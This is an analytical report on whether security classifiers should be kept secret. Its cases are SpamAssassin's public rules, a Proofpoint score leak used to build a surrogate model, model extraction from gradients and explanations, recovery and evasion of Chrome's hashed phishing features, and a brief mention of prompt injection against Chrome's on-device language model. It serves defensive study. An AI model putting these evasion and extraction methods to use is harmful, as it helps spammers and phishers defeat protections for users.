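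This is good evidence that secrecy didn't protect AOL for long, and that a defender can easily blame openness for something it didn't cause. It is weaker evidence about how much secrecy helps, because AOL was an enormous target that gave spammers good reason to put in the effort, and nobody knows how much faster they would have been with AOL's code in front of them. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about secrecy failing than working. The developers could learn about a failed secret filter from spamware documentation, but that documentation wouldn't reveal a secret that spammers never worked out.

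### A rule posted to the mailing list

In a discussion of secrecy on the same wiki (Wilton and Mason, *Rules Project*), however, project contributor Loren Wilton writes that a rule posted on the users' mailing list loses about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and is almost useless within a week. He adds that a rule sometimes recovers a little after a few months, and that in rare cases posting it makes no difference.

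All the rules were public anyway. Anyone could download them or read them on a machine running SpamAssassin, and Wilton saw no sign that this made them less effective. Contributors could also discuss a rule on the list in some detail without noticeably weakening it. Only posting the rule itself seemed to ruin it, which Wilton called "moderately strange".

Taken at face value, his observations suggest that spammers reacted when they had both the exact rule and a reason to look at it. A discussion drew attention to a rule without giving its exact text. The downloadable files gave the exact text of every rule, but spammers would have had to work out which rules were new and which were catching their mail. A post on the list gave one rule in full, probably while it was working well.

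Another explanation is that people are likely to write and post a rule while a wave of spam is at its height. When the wave ends, the rule stops catching anything, whether or not a spammer read the post. If the same sender returns months later, the rule recovers, which fits what Wilton saw. The downloadable rules had been through a slow process of testing and release, so the short-lived ones may have dropped out before anybody could notice them failing. Wilton doesn't say how many rules he had in mind or how he measured the loss. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write a batch of rules, post a random half, keep the rest private and compare how quickly each half stopped catching spam.

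I̶f attention does matter, a small disclosure can do more damage than a large one.

A complete table of weights contains more information than a note to one sender about which rule caught them, but the note is easier to act on. It would be risky to rely on the table being harder to use. Wilton hoped the project's awkward version-control system would put off the average author of spam tools, but a program can compare each day's rules with the previous day's and list the changes.

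### One rule followed for a year

Justin Mason, SpamAssassin's original author, examined the question using a single rule in 2005 and published the result on his site as *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*. The rule matched a detail of how some spam messages were put together. It hit 17.46% of the spam in the project's collection and no legitimate mail. The collection covered January 2004 to May 2005, so Mason could count the rule's hits before and after it became public.

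A contributor proposed the rule in the public bug tracker on 15 May 2004, and it entered the public code repository the next day. It reached ordinary users in mid-September, with version 3.0.0. If spammers were watching the repository, the rule's hits should have started falling in late May. If they reacted only to releases, the fall should have come after September.

Mason plotted the rule's hits in every two-hour window alongside the total volume of spam. The rule stayed about as effective as before during its four months in the repository. After the release, its effectiveness dropped a little and then declined very slowly. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam.

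He offered two explanations, both speculative. Many spammers were probably using pirated spamware and couldn't get updates. SpamAssassin may also have been too small a target to bother with, compared with the many potential victims behind AOL's filters. If the second explanation is right, the result may not apply to a filter that protects a very large share of the world's mail, because spammers would have more reason to evade it.

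Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules can last, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical rule lasts. He had no similar secret rule to compare it with, and he judged the decline from a graph. Some of that decline may be due to spammers switching software. The study also doesn't contradict Wilton. Mason's rule concerned the structure of messages, which a spammer using somebody else's software may be unable to change, while almost anyone can reword a sentence. The repository also made the rule available without drawing much attention to it.

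### Rules that told spammers what to add

Public scores had already caused damage in 2003, when some of the project's rules for recognising legitimate mail had large negative scores. On 24 March, in *Anyone seeing sneaky spam?*, David Skoll said that his customers were reporting spam that seemed designed to trigger these rules, and Jeremy Mates confirmed it. Skoll later advised administrators to set almost all negative scores to zero, because spammers could exploit widely known ones. Lindquist (2003), in *Negative scores*, replied that this was probably the most common question on the project's discussion list and that the next version would deal with it.

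That version, 2.54, came out on 12 May, seven weeks after the exchange between Skoll and Mates. It greatly reduced the scores of the rules that spammers were targeting, according to Van Dinter and Mason's *News*. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 1589*, a developer also planned to cap all scores at 4.5 points in either direction and to make the signs of legitimate mail harder to forge.

Publishing negative attributions is more dangerous than publishing positive ones, at least when senders can fake the feature. Spammers can usually add something harmless to earn a negative score without changing the rest of the message, whereas avoiding a positive score may require removing something they need. Secrecy would have hidden this weakness for a while, but it was better to give less credit for something that anyone could imitate.

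Even so, few spammers seem to have taken full advantage of the open filter. The technology writer John Gruber had expected them to test their messages against SpamAssassin until they got through. In May 2003 he reported that it had flagged all but 45 of the 450 spam messages he received in a week, and he concluded that smart spammers were very rare. His own private filters caught another 32, leaving 13 in his inbox. These figures cover one person's mail for one week, and a second filter would probably have helped even if its rules were public. Still, the example shows how a user can add a private layer to a public filter while the shared rules stay public.

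### Why the developers chose speed

Mason replied to Wilton that the loss of effectiveness was a real problem, but that an open-source project could not hide its code. The Apache Software Foundation required its projects to develop in the open. The project could, however, change how fast it responded. If spammers adapted, the developers needed to get new rules to users quickly enough to keep up.

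At that point, new rules reached users only with the next version of the whole program, and Duncan Findlay complained in the *Rules Project* plan that many had lost their effect by then. If a rule stays useful for L days after it becomes public and takes D days to reach users, they get L − D days of benefit, or none if D is larger than L. Mason's rule took about 120 days to reach a release and was still useful after a year, so users got at least eight months of benefit. With the same delay, a rule that became useless after a week would not have helped them at all, while delivery in one day would have given them six days of declining protection. But if Wilton's figure of 80% in 16 hours is right, even a daily update would arrive after most of the value had gone, unless the developers kept the rule secret until it shipped.

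The project gave contributors separate areas for experimental rules and set up nightly tests on volunteers' mail. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, describes a program that cut the time needed to recalculate the scores from several hours on powerful machines to about 15 seconds of processor time. The sa-update command let users fetch new rules without waiting for a new version of the filter. Linux Magazine's *SpamAssassin 3.3.0 Splits Off Rules* reports that separate delivery of the rules, an option in version 3.2, became the standard in 3.3.0, which came out in January 2010.

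The update channel had proved useful a few weeks earlier in fixing a problem unrelated to spammers. On 1 January 2010, Apache SpamAssassin warned that an old rule about implausible dates was adding up to 3.6 points to most mail sent in 2010 or later. Users of sa-update could fetch a correction at once. Everyone else could easily switch the rule off with one line in their settings, because it had a public name and a score they could change.

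Fast updates help only the people who install them. In March 2020 the project stopped publishing rules in a format that older versions needed, so users who hadn't upgraded to version 3.4.2 or later kept the last compatible set. They received no further fixes until they upgraded, and spammers could keep studying the same rules in the meantime.

### What Mason would still keep secret

Mason would keep information secret if investigators needed it to convict someone, because convicting a major spammer or spamware vendor could do more good than any filter. He saw much less point in secrecy that would improve filtering for a few months at a few sites. Spammers might change their methods anyway under pressure from other filters, as the AOL case had shown, and other people might discover the same information independently.

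Mason also saw advantages in provoking a response. Each change to the spamware made work for its developer and annoyed the customers, while spammers with pirated copies remained detectable. Openness also brought new people into the field. After he gave a talk on the subject at a hacker conference, Mason found that quite a few people had been studying spam without sharing what they knew.

Although he was a committed defender of public rules, he ended his list of remedies on a public wiki by saying that there were other techniques, "but let's not talk about them here".

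### The project in 2026

SpamAssassin still works on the same principles and has a fairly small group of maintainers. The June 2026 report in the Apache Software Foundation's *SpamAssassin* (2026) describes low to moderate activity and 32 people with permission to change the code, the most recent of whom joined in March 2024. In May 2025 the project began accepting contributions through GitHub, hoping to attract more developers. The number of contributors matters for the argument from outside review because public rules improve only if enough people examine them.

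The latest full release in that report is 4.0.2, from August 2025. Debian's *spamassassin* page shows that the third release candidate for 4.0.3 entered Debian Linux on 17 November 2026. The update channel still delivers new rules, which come from developers and from automated tests on spam and anonymised legitimate mail. The project replaced an old update server in February 2025 and has been strengthening the firewall on another server, which attackers often try to knock offline by flooding it with traffic. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* still include "Shouldn't the rules be kept secret?", with a link to the same defence of publishing them.

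## Proofpoint's spam scores, leaked through email headers

Proofpoint Email Protection is a commercial filter that scans an organisation's incoming mail. Like SpamAssassin, it can write scores into message headers, but Proofpoint keeps the model behind the scores secret. The headers therefore gave outsiders information that they could not get by downloading the model.

In 2019 researchers showed at DerbyCon, an American hacker conference, that these scores were enough to copy part of the filter. According to the US government's record of the flaw, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker who collected scores from headers could train a copycat classifier, study it and write emails that Proofpoint would score more favourably. The record appeared on 30 March 2020 and covers versions up to 8 September 2019. Two entries in the vulnerability catalogue dbugs,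 *PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection* (2020) and *Will Pearce*, credit Nick Landers and Will Pearce. According to AVID (2023), a database of failures in AI systems, the researchers also got messages past the live filter.

The headers contained scores, not feature attributions. The researchers got their insights from a surrogate model, so this is a case of attackers deriving the information themselves.

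None of these records gives a success rate or estimates how well the researchers would have done without the scores, so it is unknown how much the scores helped. A spammer without scores can still send test messages to an account they control and see which ones arrive, but they learn less from each test.

### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, on the standard severity scale. Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the same score, along with 4.3 under an older version of the scale. According to the code that accompanies Proofpoint's rating, an attacker can work over the internet without an account, but the attack is complex and the only harm is a small loss of confidentiality. The rating therefore covers only the leak of information about the model. It doesn't measure how useful the copy was for evasion or account for any spam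 delivered as a result.

Two of Proofpoint's recommendations stop attackers from getting the scores. A score could reach an outsider if a mail server behind the filter returned an undeliverable message with the headers still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to turn on a setting that stops mail for non-existent recipients before it reaches that server. Customers could also switch off the header containing the score. Proofpoint said customers mostly used this header to see scoring results in other services, and that removing it would not make the filter less effective.

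Both measures required customers to change their settings, and attackers would still have any scores they had already collected. Proofpoint classified the remedy as temporary in its severity code.

Proofpoint also said that most customers ran a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. This is the strongest of its points limiting the reach of the finding. In Swire's terms, it raises the uniqueness of the defence, since an attacker who has learned how the engine treats one recipient has to start again with the next. But the copy of the first engine, MLX, remains just as accurate, and customers without the second engine get no help from it. Proofpoint gave no figures for how many messages with a favourable MLX score the second engine would catch.

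Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. This would help it respond faster to a particular wave of spam, but a surrogate goes out of date only if the updates change the scores it has learned to predict. A company can add rules against new spam without retraining the underlying model, and Proofpoint did not say how often it retrained MLX. One could test this by training a surrogate and measuring how its agreement with the live filter declined over the following weeks.

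The researchers modelled an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. The less that score contributes to the final decision, the less a better score helps a message get delivered. This does not undermine the finding that the researchers could predict the score. Proofpoint added that MLX detects only spam, not viruses or malware, which also limits the possible harm.

### Why scores and gradients make copying cheaper

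A verdict of "spam" or "not spam" carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 weights and an attacker wants to know each to ten bits of precision. That is 10,000 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 10,000 verdicts. If each query instead returns a score precise to ten bits, the minimum falls to about 1,000 queries. A single query that returns the gradient gives the attacker all 1,000 weights.

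Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out how far this advantage extends beyond linear models, which a single gradient query reveals completely. They considered a neural network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0), summed over i = 1 to h

Here d is the number of input features and h is the number of hidden units, the intermediate calculations between input and output. Each hidden unit has a list of d weights, Aᵢ, and one more weight, wᵢ, that sets its effect on the output, so the network has dh + h parameters.

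A query that returns only the output gives the attacker one number, so learning the network takes at least on the order of dh queries. A gradient returns d numbers, which suggests that about h queries might be enough. Milli and colleagues gave a method that needs on the order of h log h queries and proved that it succeeds with high probability. The method works because the network is linear within each region of the input space. Crossing a border between two regions normally switches one hidden unit on or off, and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weights, apart from a sign that the method determines later. The extra factor of log h comes from searching for the borders.

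With d = 784 and h = 100, for example, the network has 78,500 parameters. The attacker needs on the order of 78,400 output queries, whereas h log h is a few hundred. These figures leave out constant factors, so they aren't exact query budgets. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. It also doesn't cover networks with more layers.

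In experiments that went beyond the proof, Milli and colleagues trained image classifiers, then trained copies on the classifiers' answers and measured the copies' accuracy on 10,000 new images. A copy of a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On a harder task with colour photographs, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 queries without gradients.

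Oksuz and colleagues call the queries without gradients "label queries", but Milli and colleagues trained the copies on the classifier's output values, not on bare labels. The score in Proofpoint's header is also an output value, so it belongs with the queries without gradients, the kind that copying a model takes more of. Researchers copied the spam model with this weaker kind of information, and they might have needed fewer queries if the header had contained gradients or detailed attributions.

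The saving shrank as the classifiers became more complex. It was about a thousandfold for a one-layer network and a hundredfold for the small convolutional networks, but only tenfold for two larger ones, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Not knowing the target's design could also reduce the saving. Gradients helped very little when Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

Gradients helped more when the attacker didn't know what data the target had seen. Using random noise instead of real digit images, a copy of the small network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 ordinary queries. Smoothing the gradients, which averages them over slightly altered versions of an input to make a clearer picture for people, made practically no difference. An operator therefore can't assume that making an explanation clearer for people makes it less useful for training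 a copy.

### How much explanations add

Thirteen of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues surveyed are about copying models, and the gain from explanations varies widely among them. The survey singles out an experiment by Yan and colleagues as a relatively clean comparison, because it kept one design and varied whether the attacker had explanations as well as predictions. Explanations raised the copy's accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on a set of colour photographs. This is a much less dramatic result than 10 queries against 1,000, but the two are hard to compare because one measures accuracy gained and the other queries saved.

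Miura and colleagues tested an attacker who had no real images to start from. With gradients, the attacker needed 2.5 million queries to match what took 20 million without them. A company would still have a good chance of noticing 2.5 million queries. Oksuz and colleagues say the result does not show that every service offering gradients is easy to copy.

Some kinds of explanation give an attacker little help. In an earlier attack by Oksuz's team, LIME and SHAP explanations of individual pixels were not informative enough to help copy image classifiers. The same attack closely copied a simple medical classifier, a logistic regression, with 100 queries, but it is unknown whether this saved any queries, because there was no comparable count for the older method. Smoothed gradients worked as well as raw ones for Milli and colleagues, but less well for Miura and colleagues on colour photographs.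 An explanation's usefulness to an attacker seems to depend on whether it preserves the particular numbers the attack uses, which is difficult to predict from the name of the method.

Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank the attacks, partly because many of the studies changed other things besides the explanation. The word "query" can also be misleading, because a service may have to run its model many times to produce one LIME explanation.

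Most of the evidence in the survey concerns images and tabular data, with much less on text. The closest example to a spam filter is Kuppa and Le-Khac's work on security classifiers, in which counterfactual explanations produced better copies than predictions alone. However, counterfactuals reveal more about a model than most explanations do. The studies support treating detailed explanations as a serious risk to a secret model, but they don't measure how much easier explanations make it to copy a spam filter.

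### When a score in a header is a flaw

Open filters put more in their headers than Proofpoint did. IETF (2021), a public archive of an internet standards body's mailing list, contains a message with a SpamAssassin-style header that lists nine rules with their scores, which add up exactly to the printed total of −2.098. Such a header reveals almost nothing beyond SpamAssassin's published rules, whereas Proofpoint's header gave outsiders evidence about a model they could not otherwise inspect.

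The official rules allow for this difference. When the record appeared, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) had no strict definition of a vulnerability. The organisations that assign CVE numbers could mostly use their own judgement, but they were supposed to count anything that broke a product's security policy. SpamAssassin's developers never promised to keep scores secret, so publishing one breaks no policy. Proofpoint's filter depended partly on outsiders not knowing its model, and the header undermined that secrecy, which made an otherwise ordinary diagnostic feature a possible leak.

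The case would be less straightforward under current rules. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Spam filtering is clearly such a technique, so spam getting through would not be enough. Someone could still argue that the header was a specific flaw in how Proofpoint had built its product, or that it violated an "implicit security policy", which the current definition of a vulnerability covers. The rules are not retroactive, so the existing record is unaffected.

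Companies also disagree about whether copying a model is a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) includes model stealing in a list of vulnerability types. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the cause is almost always unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, so any flaw lies in the application around the model. The Proofpoint case fits this description well, since customers could deal with it by changing how mail servers handled headers and undeliverable messages, without changing the model. The US database nevertheless filed it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category that does not mention leaked scores. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, writes that it remains unclear whether the CVE system is ready for AI-related flaws.

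Other commercial filters also commonly put scores in headers. Kaspersky documents header fields for a message's spam rating and the criteria behind its status, and Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* explains that Microsoft 365 adds scan results to incoming mail. Whether such fields would help anyone copy the filters depends on how precise they are, how closely they follow the model's output and who can collect many of them.

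Broadcom's *Understanding email headers in Email Security.cloud* describes how Symantec's filter writes some scores and rule names in readable form but encrypts more detailed scan results, which Symantec's analysts use to investigate mistakes. The encryption gives this diagnostic information the kind of key Kerckhoffs wanted, although the classifier itself has none. Anyone can see the header without being able to read the encrypted results, and if the key leaks, Symantec can replace it without retraining the filter.

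People who can't read an encoded field have to rely on the company to interpret it. In *Understand whey Ironport ISQ classifies as Suspected Spam*, a post on Cisco's support forum, EU-GDPR-CITIZEN asked why a Cisco filter had tagged a legitimate email as suspected spam. A Cisco employee replied that the company could decode the relevant header. But nearly two weeks after opening a support case, the sender still had no readable version, and Cisco had closed six related tickets without providing one. The recipient and the recipient's IT department had each guessed a different reason for the tag.

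## Chrome's phishing filter, with readable weights and hashed features

Google also put encoded information where outsiders could find it, in Chrome's phishing filter. A phishing page imitates a trusted site, usually to collect passwords. The filter scored pages on the user's machine, so every copy of Chrome came with the model. Google left the weights readable but hid the names of the features by hashing them. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that can't practically be turned back into the text. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues showed in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* that hashing did little to keep the names secret.

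### Why the browser does its own scoring

Chrome first compares a page's address with blocklists of known dangerous sites. Blocklists cause few false alarms, but a new phishing page isn't on them yet. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 75% of victims reached a phishing page before the lists blocked it. A filter in the browser can score the page as soon as someone opens it. It also scores the same page the victim sees, whereas a phishing site may show Google's crawlers something harmless. And Google doesn't have to receive the contents of every page people read.

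The filter runs on the user's machine, which limits its design. Pourmohamad and colleagues identify four constraints: it must use information available on the machine, keep the model simple, work fast and cover phishing in general. They reviewed 25 academic papers on phishing and found that most of the proposed defences did not meet these constraints.

The filter that Liang and colleagues studied was a logistic regression, which is a linear score converted into a probability:

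L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × (Vᵢ₁ × Vᵢ₂ × …), summed over i = 2 to 2,130

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Each W is the weight of one rule. Each V is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether, or how strongly, the page has a particular feature. Every rule after the first combines one to four features describing the page's address, structure or text. The threshold was 0.5, which corresponds to L = 0, so the filter treated a page as suspicious when the evidence for phishing was at least as strong as the evidence against it.

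A rule multiplies its features together, so its weight affects the score only when all of them are present. One rule had two features and a weight of −1.27, which SHAP would split equally between them, given a baseline of zero. The published weights therefore gave exact attributions for rules, but the attribution for a single feature depended on the method of dividing a rule's weight among its features.

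If a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome sent its address to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Google's servers could then analyse the page with a separate, private classifier, and Chrome blocked the page only if the servers confirmed that it was phishing. If the page scored less than 0.5, Chrome treated it as legitimate and skipped this check.

This arrangement lets the servers correct the local filter's false alarms but not its misses. If the local filter flags a share p of phishing pages and the servers confirm a share q of those, the two together catch p × q. A better private classifier on the servers raises q but not p. An attacker who understood the small model in the browser therefore didn't need to understand the larger one on Google's servers. A phishing page that evaded the local filter could still be blocklisted if someone reported it or Google found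 it by other means.

### Hashing guessable words

Chrome checked whether a page had a hidden feature by hashing the page's features and looking for matches in the model. Anyone with a copy of Chrome can hash a guess and look for a match, which reveals the feature's name. The attacker only has to try the words and addresses that a phishing filter might plausibly look for, not all 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs of the hash function, SHA-256, which would be far too many to search. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word phrases, and a computer making a million guesses a second would try them all in under two minutes.

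Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 feature names with about a day of computing. This gave them 1,807 complete rules, or 84.8% of the total, and parts of another 196. The other 127 rules stayed hidden. They fully recovered a smaller share of the rules that mattered most to an attacker, getting 66 of the 100 that raised the score most and 77 of the 100 that lowered it most.

A hidden feature name is a poor key because it is easy to guess and hard to replace. Google could not pick new features at random, since they had to distinguish phishing pages from legitimate ones. Replacing a guessable word with an obscure one might have made the filter less accurate.

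Google could have mixed a secret key into the hashes, but Chrome would have needed the key to score a page, so more than a billion people would have had a copy. Kerckhoffs objected to codebooks for the same reason. Symantec, by contrast, can encrypt its scan results because only its own analysts need to read them.

Liang and colleagues considered several other fixes. Longer phrases would be harder to guess blindly, but people actually write only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Google could also have stopped publishing the filter's source code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, or made the code deliberately confusing. Either would have slowed an attacker, but someone who controls the machine can always watch the program run. Spreading the weight more evenly across features, one of the repairs suggested for the four-feature classifier, would force an attacker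 to make more changes, but Liang and colleagues thought an attacker who knew the model would still find enough of them. They concluded that protecting a classifier on the user's machine was an open problem.

Liang and colleagues then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 passed the filter in what was then the latest version of Chrome. On average, changing two to four features per page was enough. The score of one imitation bank login page dropped from 0.9986 to 0.2784. They found changes that took little effort and that visitors would not notice. Google's developers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page and keep it both useful and convincing, but their argument was about the server-side classifier, not the filter in the browser.

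The 100% figure measures how well an attacker does with the recovered names. It doesn't show how much the names helped, because Liang and colleagues had no comparison group of attackers without them. Such attackers could still have scored a page on their own machines as often as they liked without Google seeing the queries, and they could have used the readable weights to see which of the unnamed rules mattered. The hashing probably did little more than slow a capable attacker down.

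Liang and colleagues published their general method and results, but withheld the sources of their guesses and used pseudonyms for the features they had exploited. Google could learn from the paper that the hashing had failed, but a phisher would have had to repeat much of the work.

### A filter that missed most phishing pages anyway

Pourmohamad and colleagues followed Chrome's filter from 2019 to 2023. In May 2020 they visited 300 pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing sites. The filter never produced a score for 34% of the pages. The most common identified cause was that the model had not loaded, which accounted for 37% of these failures.

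Pourmohamad and colleagues put the filter's detection rate at 14%, but are inconsistent about when they measured it. In one place they attribute the figure to the May 2020 test, and in another to the last of six versions of the model, where they say the earlier version detected only about 2%. If the 14% applies to the 198 pages that got a score in May 2020, the filter caught about 28 of the original 300, or 9%. Under either reading, it missed at least 86% of the phishing pages it examined. They did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many more pages Google could have caught by lowering the threshold.

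They reported their findings to the Chrome team in February 2021. The team agreed and said it was already working on improvements. A further test that July found the same problems.

Until September 2020, the filter's threshold was fixed at 0.5 in Chrome's code. After that, Google's servers sent a threshold with each new model, and the researchers saw values of about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. This let Google adjust the filter without releasing a new version of the browser, so it could fix problems faster. The threshold had become as easy to replace as a key, but it was no more secret than before, because every browser downloaded it.

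By 2022 Chrome also had a visual model, which compares a page's appearance with a list of targets. Each target has its own threshold, and Chrome treats a page as suspicious if it exceeds any of these or the older content model's threshold. An attacker then had to get past both models, though both were still on the user's machine.

Pourmohamad and colleagues tested whether the local filter helped to protect other users. They built harmless imitations of phishing sites, visited them in Chrome and watched for seven days to see which ones Google added to its blocklist. In May 2020 they left 175 sites unreported, and the desktop version of Chrome blocked one. They reported another 315 directly to Google, and it blocked 310. Google's servers could evidently recognise these pages once they were reported, but the local filter hardly ever alerted the servers to them.

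The filter was doing better by April 2023. Google blocked no ordinary fake login pages in the first half hour, but it blocked 10% within an hour and 51% within seven days, without anyone reporting them. These pages made no attempt to hide from Google's automated visitors. Google blocked four of 70 login pages that did try to hide, and none of 70 pages in a newer style that did not open with a login form.

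### How much to blame on disclosure

If a filter catches 14% of phishing pages, full disclosure can lower its detection rate by at most 14 percentage points, even if every phisher reads the model and acts on it. A better model could raise the rate by up to 86 points. In a browser with about three billion users, losing 14 points may still mean a great many victims, but secrecy would not have helped catch the 86% of phishing pages the filter already missed.

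One objection is that phishers may have caused many of the misses by studying the filter, in which case the 14% already includes the damage from disclosure. The 2024 study can't rule this out, because the researchers tested pages as they found them. Evasion by phishers is unlikely to explain the pages that got no score because the model had failed to load. For the rest, one could check whether features with negative weights are more common in the missed pages than in phishing pages from before the model's release, as they should be if phishers had been exploiting those weights.

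A newer detector also suggests that the weakness of Chrome's model was a bigger problem than its openness. In *PhishLang* (2026), Saha Roy and Nilizadeh described a browser extension that runs a small language model entirely on the user's machine. They published its code, so attackers can study it at least as easily as Chrome's filter. In their tests it detected 91% of new phishing pages, more than twice as many as the next best tool. They attribute Chrome's 14% to its use of a much weaker model for speed.

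Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also tested their detector against 16 kinds of alteration. Most failed, and the researchers developed six countermeasures against the rest. This is more testing than most academic detectors get, but phishers have had little reason to attack a research tool. The 91% shows that a local model with public code can start out strong, but not how long it would stay strong in a browser used by billions.

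Openness also helped defenders here. Pourmohamad and colleagues found the missing scores by reading Chromium's code alongside the browser's logs, which they could not have done if the filter had run on Google's servers. But Google had the same code and much more data, and was already working on improvements when the researchers contacted it, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the progress by 2023.

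### Language models, first on the device and then on Google's servers

In May 2025 Google added a language model to Chrome's defences. In *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explained that when a page showed certain signs of a fake technical-support warning, Chrome would give its contents to Gemini Nano, a model that runs on the user's device. The model extracted signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing made the final decision. The average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes, they wrote, so Google often had no chance to visit it first. By that measure, even blocking a site within an hour, as in the 2023 figures, would be too late for most attacks.

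Chrome sent these signals to Google only for people who had turned on Enhanced Protection, an optional mode of Safe Browsing. More than a billion people used it by February 2025, according to Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection*. Others benefited indirectly when Google added newly discovered sites to its blocklists. Bawa and colleagues named two possible weaknesses they were still working on. One was prompt injection, where text on the page contains instructions for the model.

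Someone with a copy of a language model can run it repeatedly and estimate attributions from its answers, even though it has no table of 2,130 rules to read. Keeping the model on the device therefore leaves it open to the kind of private, unlimited study that Liang and colleagues carried out.

In October 2026 Google moved this analysis to its own servers for Enhanced Protection users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that the server model assesses which brand a page represents, its purpose and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing combines the result with other evidence, such as the reputation of the site's domain. The text still comes from the user's browser, so Google still sees what the victim sees. The change reduces privacy because page text now leaves the device, although Google says that it does not log or keep the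 text or train models on it.

Whatever Google's reasons, the move makes the model much harder to inspect. Attackers and independent researchers can no longer examine it on their own computers and have to learn about it from its verdicts on pages they show to Google. Google says Chrome sends page text only when a site shows strong signs of a scam, so some simpler check still decides which pages the language model receives. If attackers can work out that check, they may again be able to avoid the better classifier, as they could in 2016.

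Outsiders also have little basis for judging whether the new system works better. Google now says Enhanced Protection users are ten times safer from phishing and other scams than people with the standard setting. In February 2025 it said they were twice as safe. According to Pogorelec, the new figure compares the average number of warnings each group sees. False alarms would also raise that figure, and it doesn't measure how many phishing pages Chrome misses.

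The number of warnings is likely to rise further, because Chrome now shows a milder warning on pages that only resemble known malicious ones, in addition to the full-page red warning for sites that Google is confident are dangerous. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, points out that Google did not publish the threshold between the two or the patterns that trigger the milder one. Google also did not explain how the owner of a legitimate site would learn about a warning or get a mistake reviewed. Owners and scammers can open their own pages in Chrome to see whether a warning appears, but they won't find out which part of the page caused it.

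## Malware detectors explained to analysts and to attackers

The Android malware detector Drebin, which Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014, gives reasons for its verdicts, unlike Chrome. It collects features of an app, such as the permissions requested, without running the app, and a linear classifier adds up the learned weights of the features that are present. As in SpamAssassin, those weights are also the attributions. Drebin picks the features that added most to the score and turns each into a short sentence for the phone's owner. In Arp and colleagues' tests, it caught 94% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1%.

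Arp and colleagues thought a detector should show people the reasons for its warnings. They also hoped the explanations would help researchers find patterns in malware and understand how it works. In their survey of explanations in computer security, Nadeem and colleagues list Arp and colleagues' detector, Drebin, among the tools meant to make phone users more careful.

A malware author who can run Drebin on their own app can read the same explanatory sentences as an analyst. This is the target-released acquisition path. Nadeem and colleagues complain that security researchers sometimes offer explanations to users and designers while also exposing those explanations to adversaries.

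Drebin is unusual in releasing its explanations, though. In much of the research on malware detectors, a team computes explanations of a model it already has, either to repair that model or to attack another team's model.

### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

The best evidence that explanations help defenders comes from debugging. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues recorded the events that Windows logged while 700 malicious and 699 harmless programs ran. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these logs, and the first version had an accuracy of 100%.

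SHAP attributions showed that this perfect score was largely due to faults in the team's data collection. When programs generated events faster than the logging system could save them, new entries overwrote old ones, and the classifier was detecting the resulting gaps. Gwak and colleagues changed how they stored the logs and which processes they recorded. The explanations also helped them find mislabeled samples.

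Another problem was that the malware had run in a virtual machine, for safety, while the harmless programs had run on ordinary computers. The two kinds of machine numbered their disk volumes differently, so a classifier could have scored perfectly by learning to tell the machines apart. The team left the volume numbers out of the model and reports accuracies of 99.6% and 85% on its two data sets. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, since the faulty data produced the best score.

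Nadeem and colleagues found a similar fault in a detector they trained to recognize network traffic from infected computers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic, was 86.4%. SHAP showed that it relied heavily on each connection's start time. That time reflects when somebody recorded the traffic, and every new connection starts at a time that isn't in the training data.

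The same fault was visible without SHAP in a decision tree with only nine nodes and a balanced accuracy of 83.6%. A designer willing to give up about three percentage points of balanced accuracy could therefore have found it by reading the model itself. Nadeem and colleagues recommend such models where possible, because explanations of complicated models are approximations and can mislead.

These faults seem to be common. In *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, Warnecke (2024) developed criteria for comparing explanation methods and applied them to neural networks for four security tasks. One criterion is whether an explanation stays the same when the method is run again. Warnecke also wrote an algorithm that selects a few typical explanations for a person to examine, and concluded from these that many existing models do not necessarily solve the problem they were trained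 for.

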